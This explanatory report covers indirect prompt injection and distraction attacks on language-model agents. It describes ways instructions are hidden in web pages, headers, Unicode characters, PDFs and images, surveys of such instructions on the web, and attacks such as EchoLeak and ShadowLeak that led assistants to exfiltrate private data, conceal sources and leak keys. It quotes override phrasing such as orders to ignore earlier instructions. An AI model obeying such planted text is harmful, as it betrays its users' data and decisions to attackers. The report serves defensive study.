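# Hidden Instructions and Distracting Content as Attacks on Language-Model Agents

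## How an agent can be misled by what it reads

A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, keeps track of a job over several turns, carries out plans, and changes things outside itself through its tools. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than the user. Their web pages, emails and files enter the same input as the user's request, and any of them can change what the agent does next.

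An agent may obey an instruction that somebody placed in the material it reads, as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The material may also distract the agent from its task, whether or not it contains an instruction, a failure called attention diversion in this report. The two can occur together or separately.

### What the agent receives

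A user might give an agent the harmless task of summarizing a town museum's web page. The page has the winter opening hours, a paragraph about roof repairs, a children's quiz, and, in the margin, a notice left over from last year.

Before the model writes a word of the summary, the software around it has to assemble an input. OpenAI (2025) describes one layout in its guide to the Harmony response format, which its gpt-oss models use. The museum job would run in this order:

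1. A system message, with the date and a setting for how much the model should reason.
2. The developer's instructions (keep summaries under a hundred words, say) and a list of the tools the model may call.
3. The user's request.
4. The model's own output so far: a note on what to do, and a call to the browser with the page's address.
5. The tool output, which is the text of the museum page.
6. A marker that opens the model's next message, where it starts to write.

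All of this is the agent's context. The browser runs outside the model. When it has fetched the page, the software adds the page's text to the end of the context and runs the model again on all of it. If the agent needs a second page, the software repeats these steps, and the context grows.

Before text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, defines tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word. Each token has a number. The museum request might come to a dozen tokens and the page to a thousand. Tokens also mark the boundaries between messages. In Harmony, token 200006 opens a message, and the name of a role or a tool follows it. Each part of the input therefore has a label, but there is no separate channel for instructions. The model receives the request and the museum page as parts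 of one sequence, and it has to learn in training what the labels mean for its behaviour.

OpenAI's Harmony format ranks the roles, with the developer above the user and tool output at the bottom. The Model Spec gives tool output no authority by default, so a model should treat an instruction inside it only as information about the page. But OpenAI also writes in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so only experiments can show how well a given model follows the ranking.

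### Whose instructions count

Untrusted content is material that the agent reads while working and whose author has no authority to instruct it. Agents can't simply ignore every instruction they find in a file or on a page, because users often give such text authority. Somebody who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to respect the project's README file. OpenAI treats this as implicit delegation and tells its models to consider how much the user probably knows about the text and controls it. A project file in the working directory gets more trust than a stray download, and a random web page gets none. When the museum's visitor asks for a summary, none of the page's instructions are part of the task, but some would be if the visitor had asked the agent to book a tour by following the steps on the page.

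The same logic applies to commercial content. A seller may describe its product however it likes, but *Who Is Your Agent Serving* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) points out that the right to publish a description does not include the right to direct the buyer's agent.

Prompt injection works because a model can follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, usually to get around the developer's instructions. The Model Spec gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, email or file, and an agent working for someone else reads it.

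Pasted text is hard to classify because users often send words they did not write. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit in which a website secretly adds a prompt to text that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT. The prompt arrives inside the user's message, but the user did not write it and may never have noticed it. Authorship seems a better test than position here, which makes this an indirect injection. OpenAI similarly says its models should try to infer where pasted material begins, treat it as quoted text, and check with the user before taking any action with serious consequences.

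### Commands, side tasks and clutter

Suppose somebody adds a line to the museum page, in white type on a white background, with an instruction for any AI system to recommend a particular ticket reseller. A person looking at the page sees nothing unusual, but the browser tool passes the line to the agent with everything else, and the agent's summary ends by recommending the reseller. Such a line is a concealed command, or hidden instruction, and is always written deliberately.

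Instructions planted deliberately are not always malicious, though. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages, most of them out of human sight. They sorted the instructions by purpose, sometimes giving one instruction several labels. They labelled 8,894 as attempts to disrupt systems reading the page, 4,093 as attempts to keep automated systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 as attempts to expose bots (for instance, by having any AI that fills in a form include a telltale word), and only 13 as attempts to extract data. Site owners who want to keep scrapers away have little in common with thieves, but both use injected instructions, and either can mislead an innocent user's agent.

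An embedded side task is work inside the content that competes with the user's task. In the museum's quiz, for example, children work out a bell's age from two dates. If the agent returns the answer instead of a summary, it has failed even though no attacker was involved. Attackers can also use side tasks. One of the most common templates that Khodayari and colleagues found, with 1,463 instances, is both a side task and an injected command, since it combines an order to ignore earlier instructions with a request for a story on some topic.

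An agent can also be misled by text that contains no command or task, such as last year's notice in the margin of a page, which lists outdated opening hours. If the agent puts those hours in its summary, it has made an error without following any instruction. Such failures are mostly accidental, because ordinary pages are full of leftover text, adverts and links elsewhere, but an adversary can also plant irrelevant material on purpose.

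Commands can also mislead an agent by accident. A manual may include instructions for its human readers to delete some files, and an agent that was only meant to read the manual may treat those instructions as meant for it. Greshake and colleagues noted in early 2023 that retrieved text had already triggered hostile replies from a chatbot that nobody was attacking.

Extra text sometimes helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a case in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to complete a sentence about the language people in Argentina speak. Its top answers were "love" and "football". Putting an extra sentence about Russia and Russian in front moved "Spanish" up the ranking. A text is a distractor only if it competes with the task, so it is hard to identify one by looking at the text alone.

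### Two meanings of attention

People say that an agent's attention wandered when it solves the quiz and leaves out the summary the user requested. This describes the agent's behaviour, and anyone can check it by comparing the agent's output with the user's request.

Engineers use the same word for a calculation inside the model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, components called attention heads determine how much each token so far contributes to the next step. A head gives every token *j* a score *s*ⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

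*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the total is fixed, a head that puts more weight on one stretch of text must put less on the rest.

The attention calculation may sometimes cause an agent's behaviour, but the weight a model gives a text does not reliably show whether the text has misled it. A model has to draw on the museum page to summarise it, so heavy weight on the page is expected. A model that warns its user about the white-on-white line has also processed that line, and some heads may have weighted it heavily, even though the model has stayed on task. An agent can also drift off to the quiz while the few heads a researcher is watching look normal. *Llama See, Llama Do* notes that "contextual entrainment", its term for a model's pull towards words already in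 the prompt, implies no link to human cognition, and the same caution applies to "attention".

### Where the ideas came from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that when GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence containing an instruction to output something else, it followed the instruction instead, even with a warning in the prompt that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

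The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a command can get it executed. Developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by joining their instructions to a user's text. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

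Perez and Ribeiro (2022) followed in November with *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a systematic study of GPT-3. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the model's assigned task with another, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

All this work assumed a malicious user. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues considered the case where the user is innocent and the attacker is someone else. Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing Chat sidebar that could read and summarise the open page, which is almost exactly the museum job. Greshake and colleagues found that text on the page could steer the sidebar even when the user could not see that text. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

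Research on distraction began with grade-school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to word problems and saw performance drop sharply, even though no attacker was involved. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models were still significantly sensitive to such information.

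### From an injection on the page to harm

Reports of prompt injection often conflate four events: an injection is present, the model recognises it, the model follows it, and harm results. Each can occur without the next, and a model can follow an injection without recognising it.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found on real pages, prepared each page in four formats, from stripped plain text to the full server response, and had 13 models summarise the results, for a total of 5,200 runs. Added up across the groups of models, their counts show that models explicitly flagged the injection in 838 runs (16%) and followed it in 81 (1.6%). In another 654 runs the model produced an error, usually because the page was too long for it. In most of the remaining runs, the model neither flagged the injection nor followed it.

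In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and complied anyway. In some of these, it switched to German as instructed, or produced the requested text along with a warning about the injection. So a model that spots an injection may still follow it. The other 75 compliant runs included no warning, so a user would have had only the strange output as a clue.

An injection on a page may never reach the model if the tool that fetches the page discards the part containing it. When a model continues its task normally, it may have resisted the injection or never received it.

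The experiment did not test for harm, since the models only wrote summaries. An unexpected summary in German is a nuisance, but if an agent with access to the user's email followed a hidden instruction in the same way, the result could be serious. The severity depends on the agent's tools and permissions as much as on the model.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect on users' decisions. They inserted instructions into a seller's product information, had GPT-5 advise simulated users, and counted how often the users approved the seller's product. Compared with neutral product information, approval rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. These effects are large, but they don't yet measure harm. The users were language models, and the seller's product was designed to be the stronger option in a third of the scenarios, so some users who followed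 the steered advice got the better product.

### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If a tester plants the reseller line on the museum page, runs the job 200 times and gets 9 summaries that recommend the reseller, the rate is 9/200, or 4.5%.

The measured success rate of an injection depends on which trials are counted. In the test by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed the injection in 50 of 1,200 runs, or 4.2%. The rate is about 5.0% if the 195 runs that ended in an error are excluded, and it was 8.0% on plain text alone. A low rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because attackers rarely stop at one attempt. If each attempt has a 4% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

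The measure doesn't apply to last year's opening hours, because there is no attacker with a goal for the agent to carry out. Researchers instead compare the agent's accuracy with and without the distracting material. If an agent gets the hours right on 90 of 100 clean pages, but on only 72 when the old notice is added, its accuracy has fallen by 18 percentage points.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs. The detector scores each input by how much it looks like an attack, and AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless pages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a harmless page (the exception is 0.4 against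 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

The figure does not settle which score should trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 0.65, this detector misses one attack and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches all three attacks but also flags a harmless page. On the open web, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones because injections are rare. In their main web sample, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 in a million. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 8 injections. They searched for known phrasings, so the true number of injections is certainly higher, but even if it were a hundred times higher, false alarms would outnumber injections by more than ten to one.

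## How instructions are hidden from people but reach the model

A visitor to the museum page and an agent summarising it start from the same file, but the visitor's browser turns it into a picture, while the agent's tool usually turns it into text. If the tool keeps content that the browser doesn't show, somebody can put an instruction there that only the agent will read.

### Two versions of one page

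When a browser requests a page, the server sends back headers and a body. The headers are short technical fields, such as the file type, and the browser never displays them. The body is usually HTML, the markup language of the web. The browser parses it into a tree of elements (paragraphs, images, links), applies the style rules that set each element's colour, size and position, runs any scripts, and paints the result on the screen.

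A simple text extractor parses the HTML, walks through the tree and keeps the text. Because it never applies the style rules, white text on a white background comes out like any other text.

Developers have good reasons to work this way. *Caesar* (2026) describes an agent that explores the web to answer open-ended questions. The agent converts HTML and PDF files to plain text and strips out scripts and tags so that the model has less irrelevant material to process. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls the raw page structure impractical for realistic web applications and favors the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, buttons and text that browsers build for screen readers. Many sites label their controls badly, though, so developers often combine the outline with screenshots. The hidden instructions that reach a model therefore depend on which of these versions its agent uses.

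Pages can also show people content that a text extractor would miss. *WebFovea* (2026), an agent that works mainly from screenshots, encountered sites that disguise digits by storing them as obscure characters, which only the site's own font draws as numbers. On one site, the disguised characters made up 3.5% of a line, and they were the value the agent needed.

### A test page about bin collections

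In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tried several kinds of concealment at once. He published a fake council page about bin collections, which gave a subscription price of £52, and hid six instructions for AI assistants in it. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him the subscription was free.

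| Where the instruction was | What a visitor saw | What the extractor passed on |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the HTML | Nothing | Nothing |
| A block with its display switched off | Nothing | The full text |
| White text on a white background | Blank space | The full text |
| The alternative text of an image | The image | Nothing |
| An element one pixel in size | Nothing noticeable | The full text |
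| A visible note to AI assistants | The note | The full text |

The visible note and three of the five concealed instructions reached the model. The extractor kept only ordinary text, so it dropped the HTML comment and the image description. Another extractor might well keep image descriptions, since they are often useful.

Saxton then asked his multi-agent system about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent. The test covered only one page with rather blunt instructions, and Saxton does not rely on the model to refuse instructions on other pages.

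### Parts of a page that browsers do not display

Khodayari and colleagues found that 10,779 of their 15,387 confirmed injections, or 70%, were in parts of the server's response that browsers never display.

Most of these (7,887) were in headers. Site operators had invented header names for the purpose, and the header X-AI alone accounted for 6,535 injections. Another 1,996 were in structured data, mostly blocks of machine-readable facts that sites publish for search engines, and 675 were in code comments. The last 221 were in metadata such as page titles and the short descriptions that messaging apps display when somebody shares a link, so they could also reach an agent that never opened the page.

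An operator who puts a notice in a header may not mean to deceive anyone, because headers are a normal place to leave messages for software. The agent's user still can't see the notice. Headers held 51% of all the injections, but they are a poor way to reach many agents, because an agent that receives only the body of a page would get none of the injections in its headers.

A site can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people. Khodayari and colleagues could not have detected this, because their archive holds only one copy of each page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites both as an ordinary browser and under 15 other declared identities, most of them crawlers or AI agents. They loaded each page several times as a browser to measure how much it changed by itself, so that they would not mistake rotating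 headlines for cloaking.

Only four sites sent AI systems text that was addressed to them and not sent to browsers. Two of these served documentation for coding agents, and a third added a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent every AI identity a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, while ordinary browsers and Google's search crawler got the article without it. The true number could be higher, since a site might send such text only to agents it can verify by network address, and Chen and colleagues could check only one such agent, Anthropic's.

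Sites more often address models through a file called llms.txt, which 1,144 of 6,648 domains (17%) published. On about 70 sites, the file contained instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend. Anyone can open the file, but a person browsing the site would probably never come across it. Chen and colleagues asked six open-weight models questions about these sites, with and without the instructions in the file. Including the instructions raised the share of answers that followed them by about 7 percentage points.

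Sites rarely serve separate pages to agents, so instructions are mostly hidden within a file that both browsers and agents receive. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages for AI systems contained phrasing typical of text addressed to agents, and 76 of them sent the same text to browsers.

### Styling

Khodayari and colleagues found the remaining 4,608 confirmed injections in ordinary page elements, where only styling could hide them. In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, they loaded the pages in a real browser, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, and looked for each injection. Styling hid 2,703 of the 2,939 injections they could still find (92%), and the other 236 were visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared from their pages, and 86 were on pages that would not load.

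Together with the injections in undisplayed parts, these bring the hidden share to just over 87% of the collection. This estimate is conservative because it counts every injection that had disappeared as if it had been visible.

The most common methods were these:

- text in nearly the same colour as its background (2,397 cases)
- another element placed on top of the text (1,860)
- text outside the visible part of the page (1,802)
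- extremely small type (1,358)
- an element no more than a pixel wide or high (851)

Switching off an element's display, perhaps the most obvious method, was used only 281 times. The counts for all ten methods add up to 8,726, so each hidden injection used more than three methods on average. The most common combination was tiny type, matching colours and an overlapping element.

Some of the tests could count readable text as hidden. The colour test flagged any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, but many people can read mid-grey type that falls just short of it. The position test compared the text's location with the visible window, so it may have flagged text that a visitor would find by scrolling down. Since most of the hidden injections were flagged by several tests, the total is probably more reliable than the count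 for any one method.

A text extractor passes on all of this hidden text, while a screenshot leaves most of it out. The accessibility tree, which screen readers use, normally omits elements with their display switched off, but it includes white text on a white background, so an agent that reads the tree receives that text too.

### Invisible characters

Instructions can also be hidden without any styling. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes characters with no visible shape, such as those that join letters in certain scripts or control the direction of text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect. Other programs might display some of these as boxes or gaps.

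A message encoded in these characters can sit between two visible words and survive copying and pasting. Converting the text to plain text may not remove it either. The reader sees an ordinary sentence, but the model may receive extra tokens, which it still has to recognize as meaningful.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often that happens. Each of 30 trivia questions had a correct answer and came with an invisible instruction to give a different one. Graves used two encodings and five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and varied whether the model could run Python code and whether the developer's instructions contained hints about the encoding. Across 8,308 outputs, the results depended heavily on both:

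| Conditions | Share of answers that followed the invisible instruction |
|---|---|
| No code tool, no hint | At most 1.1% |
| Code tool, no hint | 0% to 11% |
| Code tool and decoding hints | Up to 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations |

With a code tool, a model could write a few lines of Python to decode the message. The hints mattered as much as the tool, because without them the model rarely tried to decode it. The effect also varied by company. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in one encoding and almost none in the other. Claude Opus 4 followed every message in that second encoding.

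The range of 0% to 11% is a better guide to indirect prompt injection than the near-100% rates, at least for these models, which have since been superseded. For the near-100% rates, Graves put the hints in the developer's instructions, which an attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't write.

### Text layers in documents

A PDF can also show people different text from what a model reads. To draw a word, a PDF viewer looks up each character's shape in a font. To extract the word, software looks up which letter each character stands for, often in a separate table. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard does not require the two results to match. The separation is useful for searching, copying and screen readers, and it existed long before people gave PDFs to language models.

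Liu and Ming looked systematically for places where the drawn page and the extracted text can come apart, and confirmed 25, in four families:

| Family | Gaps | What the person sees | What the extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | One word, such as "safe" | A different word, such as "fraud" |
| Hidden text | 11 | A normal page | The page plus text that the viewer never paints, or paints out of sight |
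| Reading order | 3 | Columns that read across, row by row | The same words, one column at a time |
| Font decoding | 8 | Normal letters | Wrong letters, guessed from incomplete font information |

Only the second family involves hidden text in the usual sense. Where the text has been replaced, everything in the document is visible, so a search for invisible words would find nothing.

All 16 PDF tools that Liu and Ming tested had gaps, ranging from 9 in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in Pdfium. Liu and Ming then sent documents to seven commercial AI services and asked for summaries or answers to simple questions. Between 12 and 21 of the gaps changed the output, depending on the service. A gap counted if it worked even once in ten attempts, but most of those that worked did so at least eight times. In 1,260 control runs with the gap removed, the planted text never appeared in the output. Liu and Ming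 planted false claims and wrong answers, not commands, so their experiment tests whether hidden text reaches the model and is treated as part of the document, but not whether the model would obey a command hidden the same way.

The software that prepares the document seems to matter more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different sizes were exposed to the same 15 gaps. Google's Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 through its programming interface and to none in its web chat when the document was short. When Liu and Ming padded the document with harmless pages, still no gaps worked in the chat at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 of the 25 worked at 120 pages, with no sign to users that anything had changed. The chat service probably reads short documents as page images and switches to extracted text for long ones, perhaps to save money.

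*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that white text in scientific papers reached ChatGPT and the tools that read the PDF's source, but not Gemini's web service or a text-recognition tool given images of the pages.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) traces the use of hidden text from a researcher's demonstration on his own web page in March 2023, through job applicants who put white text in their résumés, to authors who hid requests for favourable reviews in their preprints. Conference organisers have since used hidden text too. According to *IntraGuard* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICML used it in 2026 to catch 398 reviewers who had broken its reviewing policy, and rejected those reviewers' own submissions.

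Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, hid text much milder than a command in a PDF's text layer. He prepared two algebra quizzes that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of one also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, along with a request that any AI solver name its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. He gave each quiz to two assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

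Neither assistant produced the line from the film, complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. But both assistants correctly solved the sixth problem and mentioned that it was not on the visible page.

Whether this was a failure is debatable. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a teacher who received one extra solution with an explanation would lose very little. Still, the file's author had added to the work the assistants did for somebody else, without giving an order that looked suspicious. Howard ran each assistant once on each quiz, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

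### Faint text in images

An agent that works from page images avoids most of these problems, but software can detect contrasts that people miss. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib, of the browser company Brave, describe putting pale blue text on a yellow background inside an image. A person sees what looks like a plain yellow area. When a user of Perplexity's Comet browser took a screenshot and asked about it, the browser's assistant read the words and treated them as part of the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether the model or a separate text-recognition program had read them, because Comet's code is not public.

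Nobody can find such text by searching the text of web pages, so the large web surveys include no estimate of how common it is.

### Who puts hidden instructions on the web

Khodayari and colleagues collected known phrases from research papers, blogs and security reports, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search phrases. The search returned 31,206 matches, and two reviewers sorted similar matches in groups and the rest individually. Only about half were instructions to an AI system. Many of the rest were tutorials, news articles or code examples. Google had the same problem when it scanned the same public web archive, Common Crawl, in 2026. Research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection swamped its results.

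In the archive, the confirmed injections came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. The researchers found the other hosts by searching two internet-scanning services for the same phrases. Those results add to the collection but can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

The 15,387 injections use only 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another, which tells the model to repeat one fixed phrase, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Almost exactly the same number of hosts used a header called X-LLM, which suggests that a single product or shared configuration put the instruction on all of them. The number of hosts therefore doesn't show how many people decided to include the instruction.

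The sites' own operators placed 81% of the injections in the archive. Contributors, such as people who wrote job advertisements, added 18%, and ordinary users added 2% in comments. The researchers found copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and two-thirds of those pages already had an injection then.

The operators' motives are harder to determine. Khodayari and colleagues classed disruption and data extraction as offensive, along with 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations, such as demands for good reviews or citations. They classed protecting content and exposing bots as defensive. They could not assign a clear purpose to 2,632 injections.

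Disruptive instructions appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and instructions protecting content appeared on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts (79%) must have had both. A site owner who tells a visiting model to output random numbers may only want to keep scrapers away, so the wording alone is not enough to tell whether the instruction is an attack or a defense.

### How page format affects compliance

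In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, the format of the page affected how often the 13 models obeyed an injection. The four formats were plain text, HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a snapshot, which is a structured outline of the page as the browser rendered it. Each format had 1,300 runs, and the last column below excludes runs that ended in an error.

| Format | Followed the injection | Ended in an error | Followed it, errors excluded |
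|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Small models followed injections most often, at 8% on plain text. The other ten models followed an injection in only 31 runs, roughly 27 of them on plain text.

Khodayari and colleagues argue that plain text is riskier because it removes the signs of concealment. In HTML, the reseller line on the museum page might have a style rule that makes it white, or sit inside a comment. A model can use either clue to identify the line as suspicious. After an extractor converts the page to plain text, the line looks like any other sentence between the roof repairs and the children's quiz.

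Work on PDFs supports the idea that evidence of hidden instructions is often in a file's structure. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a collection of 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. They note that extracting the text can discard its position, its font, and whether a viewer would display it at all. PromptGuard, a program that looks for injections in text, missed most of them when it had only the extracted words. Detectors that used only structure did poorly at telling injected files from harmless ones with similar modifications. A detector that used both words and structure ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart in all 973 test pairs. A detector that used only the words got perfect scores, but it failed checks for reliance on accidental features of the collection.

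The web experiment can't show that lost clues are the whole explanation, though, because the formats also differ in length and content. A single line may have less influence in a long HTML file than in a page of plain text. A snapshot can leave out elements that the browser doesn't display, and plain text contains no headers, so some injections may never have reached the model in those formats. If some plain-text runs contained no injection, the compliance rate among the rest would be higher than 3.9%.

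Errors lower the compliance rates on long inputs but explain little of the gap. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%. This correction is imperfect because the small models, which complied most often, were also the most likely to fail on long pages.

The sample was also limited because the search found only explicit, mostly English phrases, and 99% of the injections were direct orders to drop the current task. Models may have learned to recognise that kind of order, so an instruction with less familiar wording might succeed more or less often. The models also had no tools and only wrote summaries, so the test could not measure how often an agent with access to an email account would act on what it read.

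## Documented attacks on deployed assistants and agents

Security companies have published many reports of attacks on commercial assistants, which search their users' mail, run code and sometimes spend money. The reports describe many planted instructions and a fair number of successful test attacks, but very few confirmed victims.

### EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send an employee an email that Copilot may read.

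Researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of a security company, turned this into an attack that they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that looks like a guide to office matters such as leave and onboarding, with the same instructions under each topic.
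2. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets the email through, because it addresses its instructions to the employee and never mentions AI.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those topics, and the search returns part of the email.
4. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

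The last step had to get past two more protections. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links in a less common notation. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own. One approved address belonged to a Teams service that fetched outside pages on request, so the service passed the data on.

Ravia calls the attack zero-click because the employee never has to open the email or follow a link. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email, but questions on various office topics did so. The attacker could get anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and any internal documents the search had returned. The email also contained an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot did not list the email as a source.

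An employee who opened the email could have read the instructions, since Ravia describes no white text or invisible characters, and taken them for slightly odd advice. A classifier would struggle with them because they looked so ordinary. He thinks the clearest warning sign was that a message from outside the organisation told the model to use data from inside it, which he calls an "LLM scope violation".

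The attack's novelty is debatable. Ravia presents it as the first of its kind in a major AI application. In a short comment on his report, Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which sent out stolen data when the user clicked a link. He calls the combination they share the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

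Aim Labs told Microsoft about CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The details came out on June 11. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* notes that customers did not have to do anything, because Microsoft runs the service. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

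The flaw has no known victims. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed it had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, credits the private disclosure with preventing harm.

### Agents that browse the web

ShadowLeak, which became public in September 2025, was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to answer research questions. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. The attacker sent an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that data. An agent that read the email while working through the inbox could follow these instructions because it could search the mail and open web pages. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated controlled tests. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to the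 security company Darktrace.

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the request that began the leak, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it. The lack of reported victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary data theft.

Attackers can also put instructions in a link, using a method Darktrace describes that places them after the # sign in the web address. The link leads to a genuine site, but a browser assistant that reads the whole address may follow them and add a phishing link or false contact details to its answer. Searching the site's pages would not reveal the instructions, because they exist only in the link.

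### Coding agents

Coding agents often read text from strangers, since anyone can usually propose changes to or comment on public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (Daily AI Bites, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan found he could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft by putting instructions in comments and in the titles of proposed changes. The agents exposed API keys and GitHub tokens, which give access to accounts much as passwords do.

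Guan was testing the agents, and all three companies paid him for the discovery. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw. The lack of notice matters more for software that customers install than for Copilot, which Microsoft could fix for everyone at once. A team running an old version of a coding agent may have no other way to learn that it needs to update.

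An agent's environment can also mislead it without any injected instruction. In August 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an attack on coding agents by the researcher Johann Rehberger. Three days later, he added a correction after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from a website. Willison calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the environment leads the agent into the exploit. A test that only checks whether an agent obeys injected instructions would miss such an attack.

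### What people plant on live websites

Researchers carried out all of these attacks and intended to report them. Google looked for instructions planted by other people by searching Common Crawl for familiar prompt-injection phrases. Its Gemini model then classified each match by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

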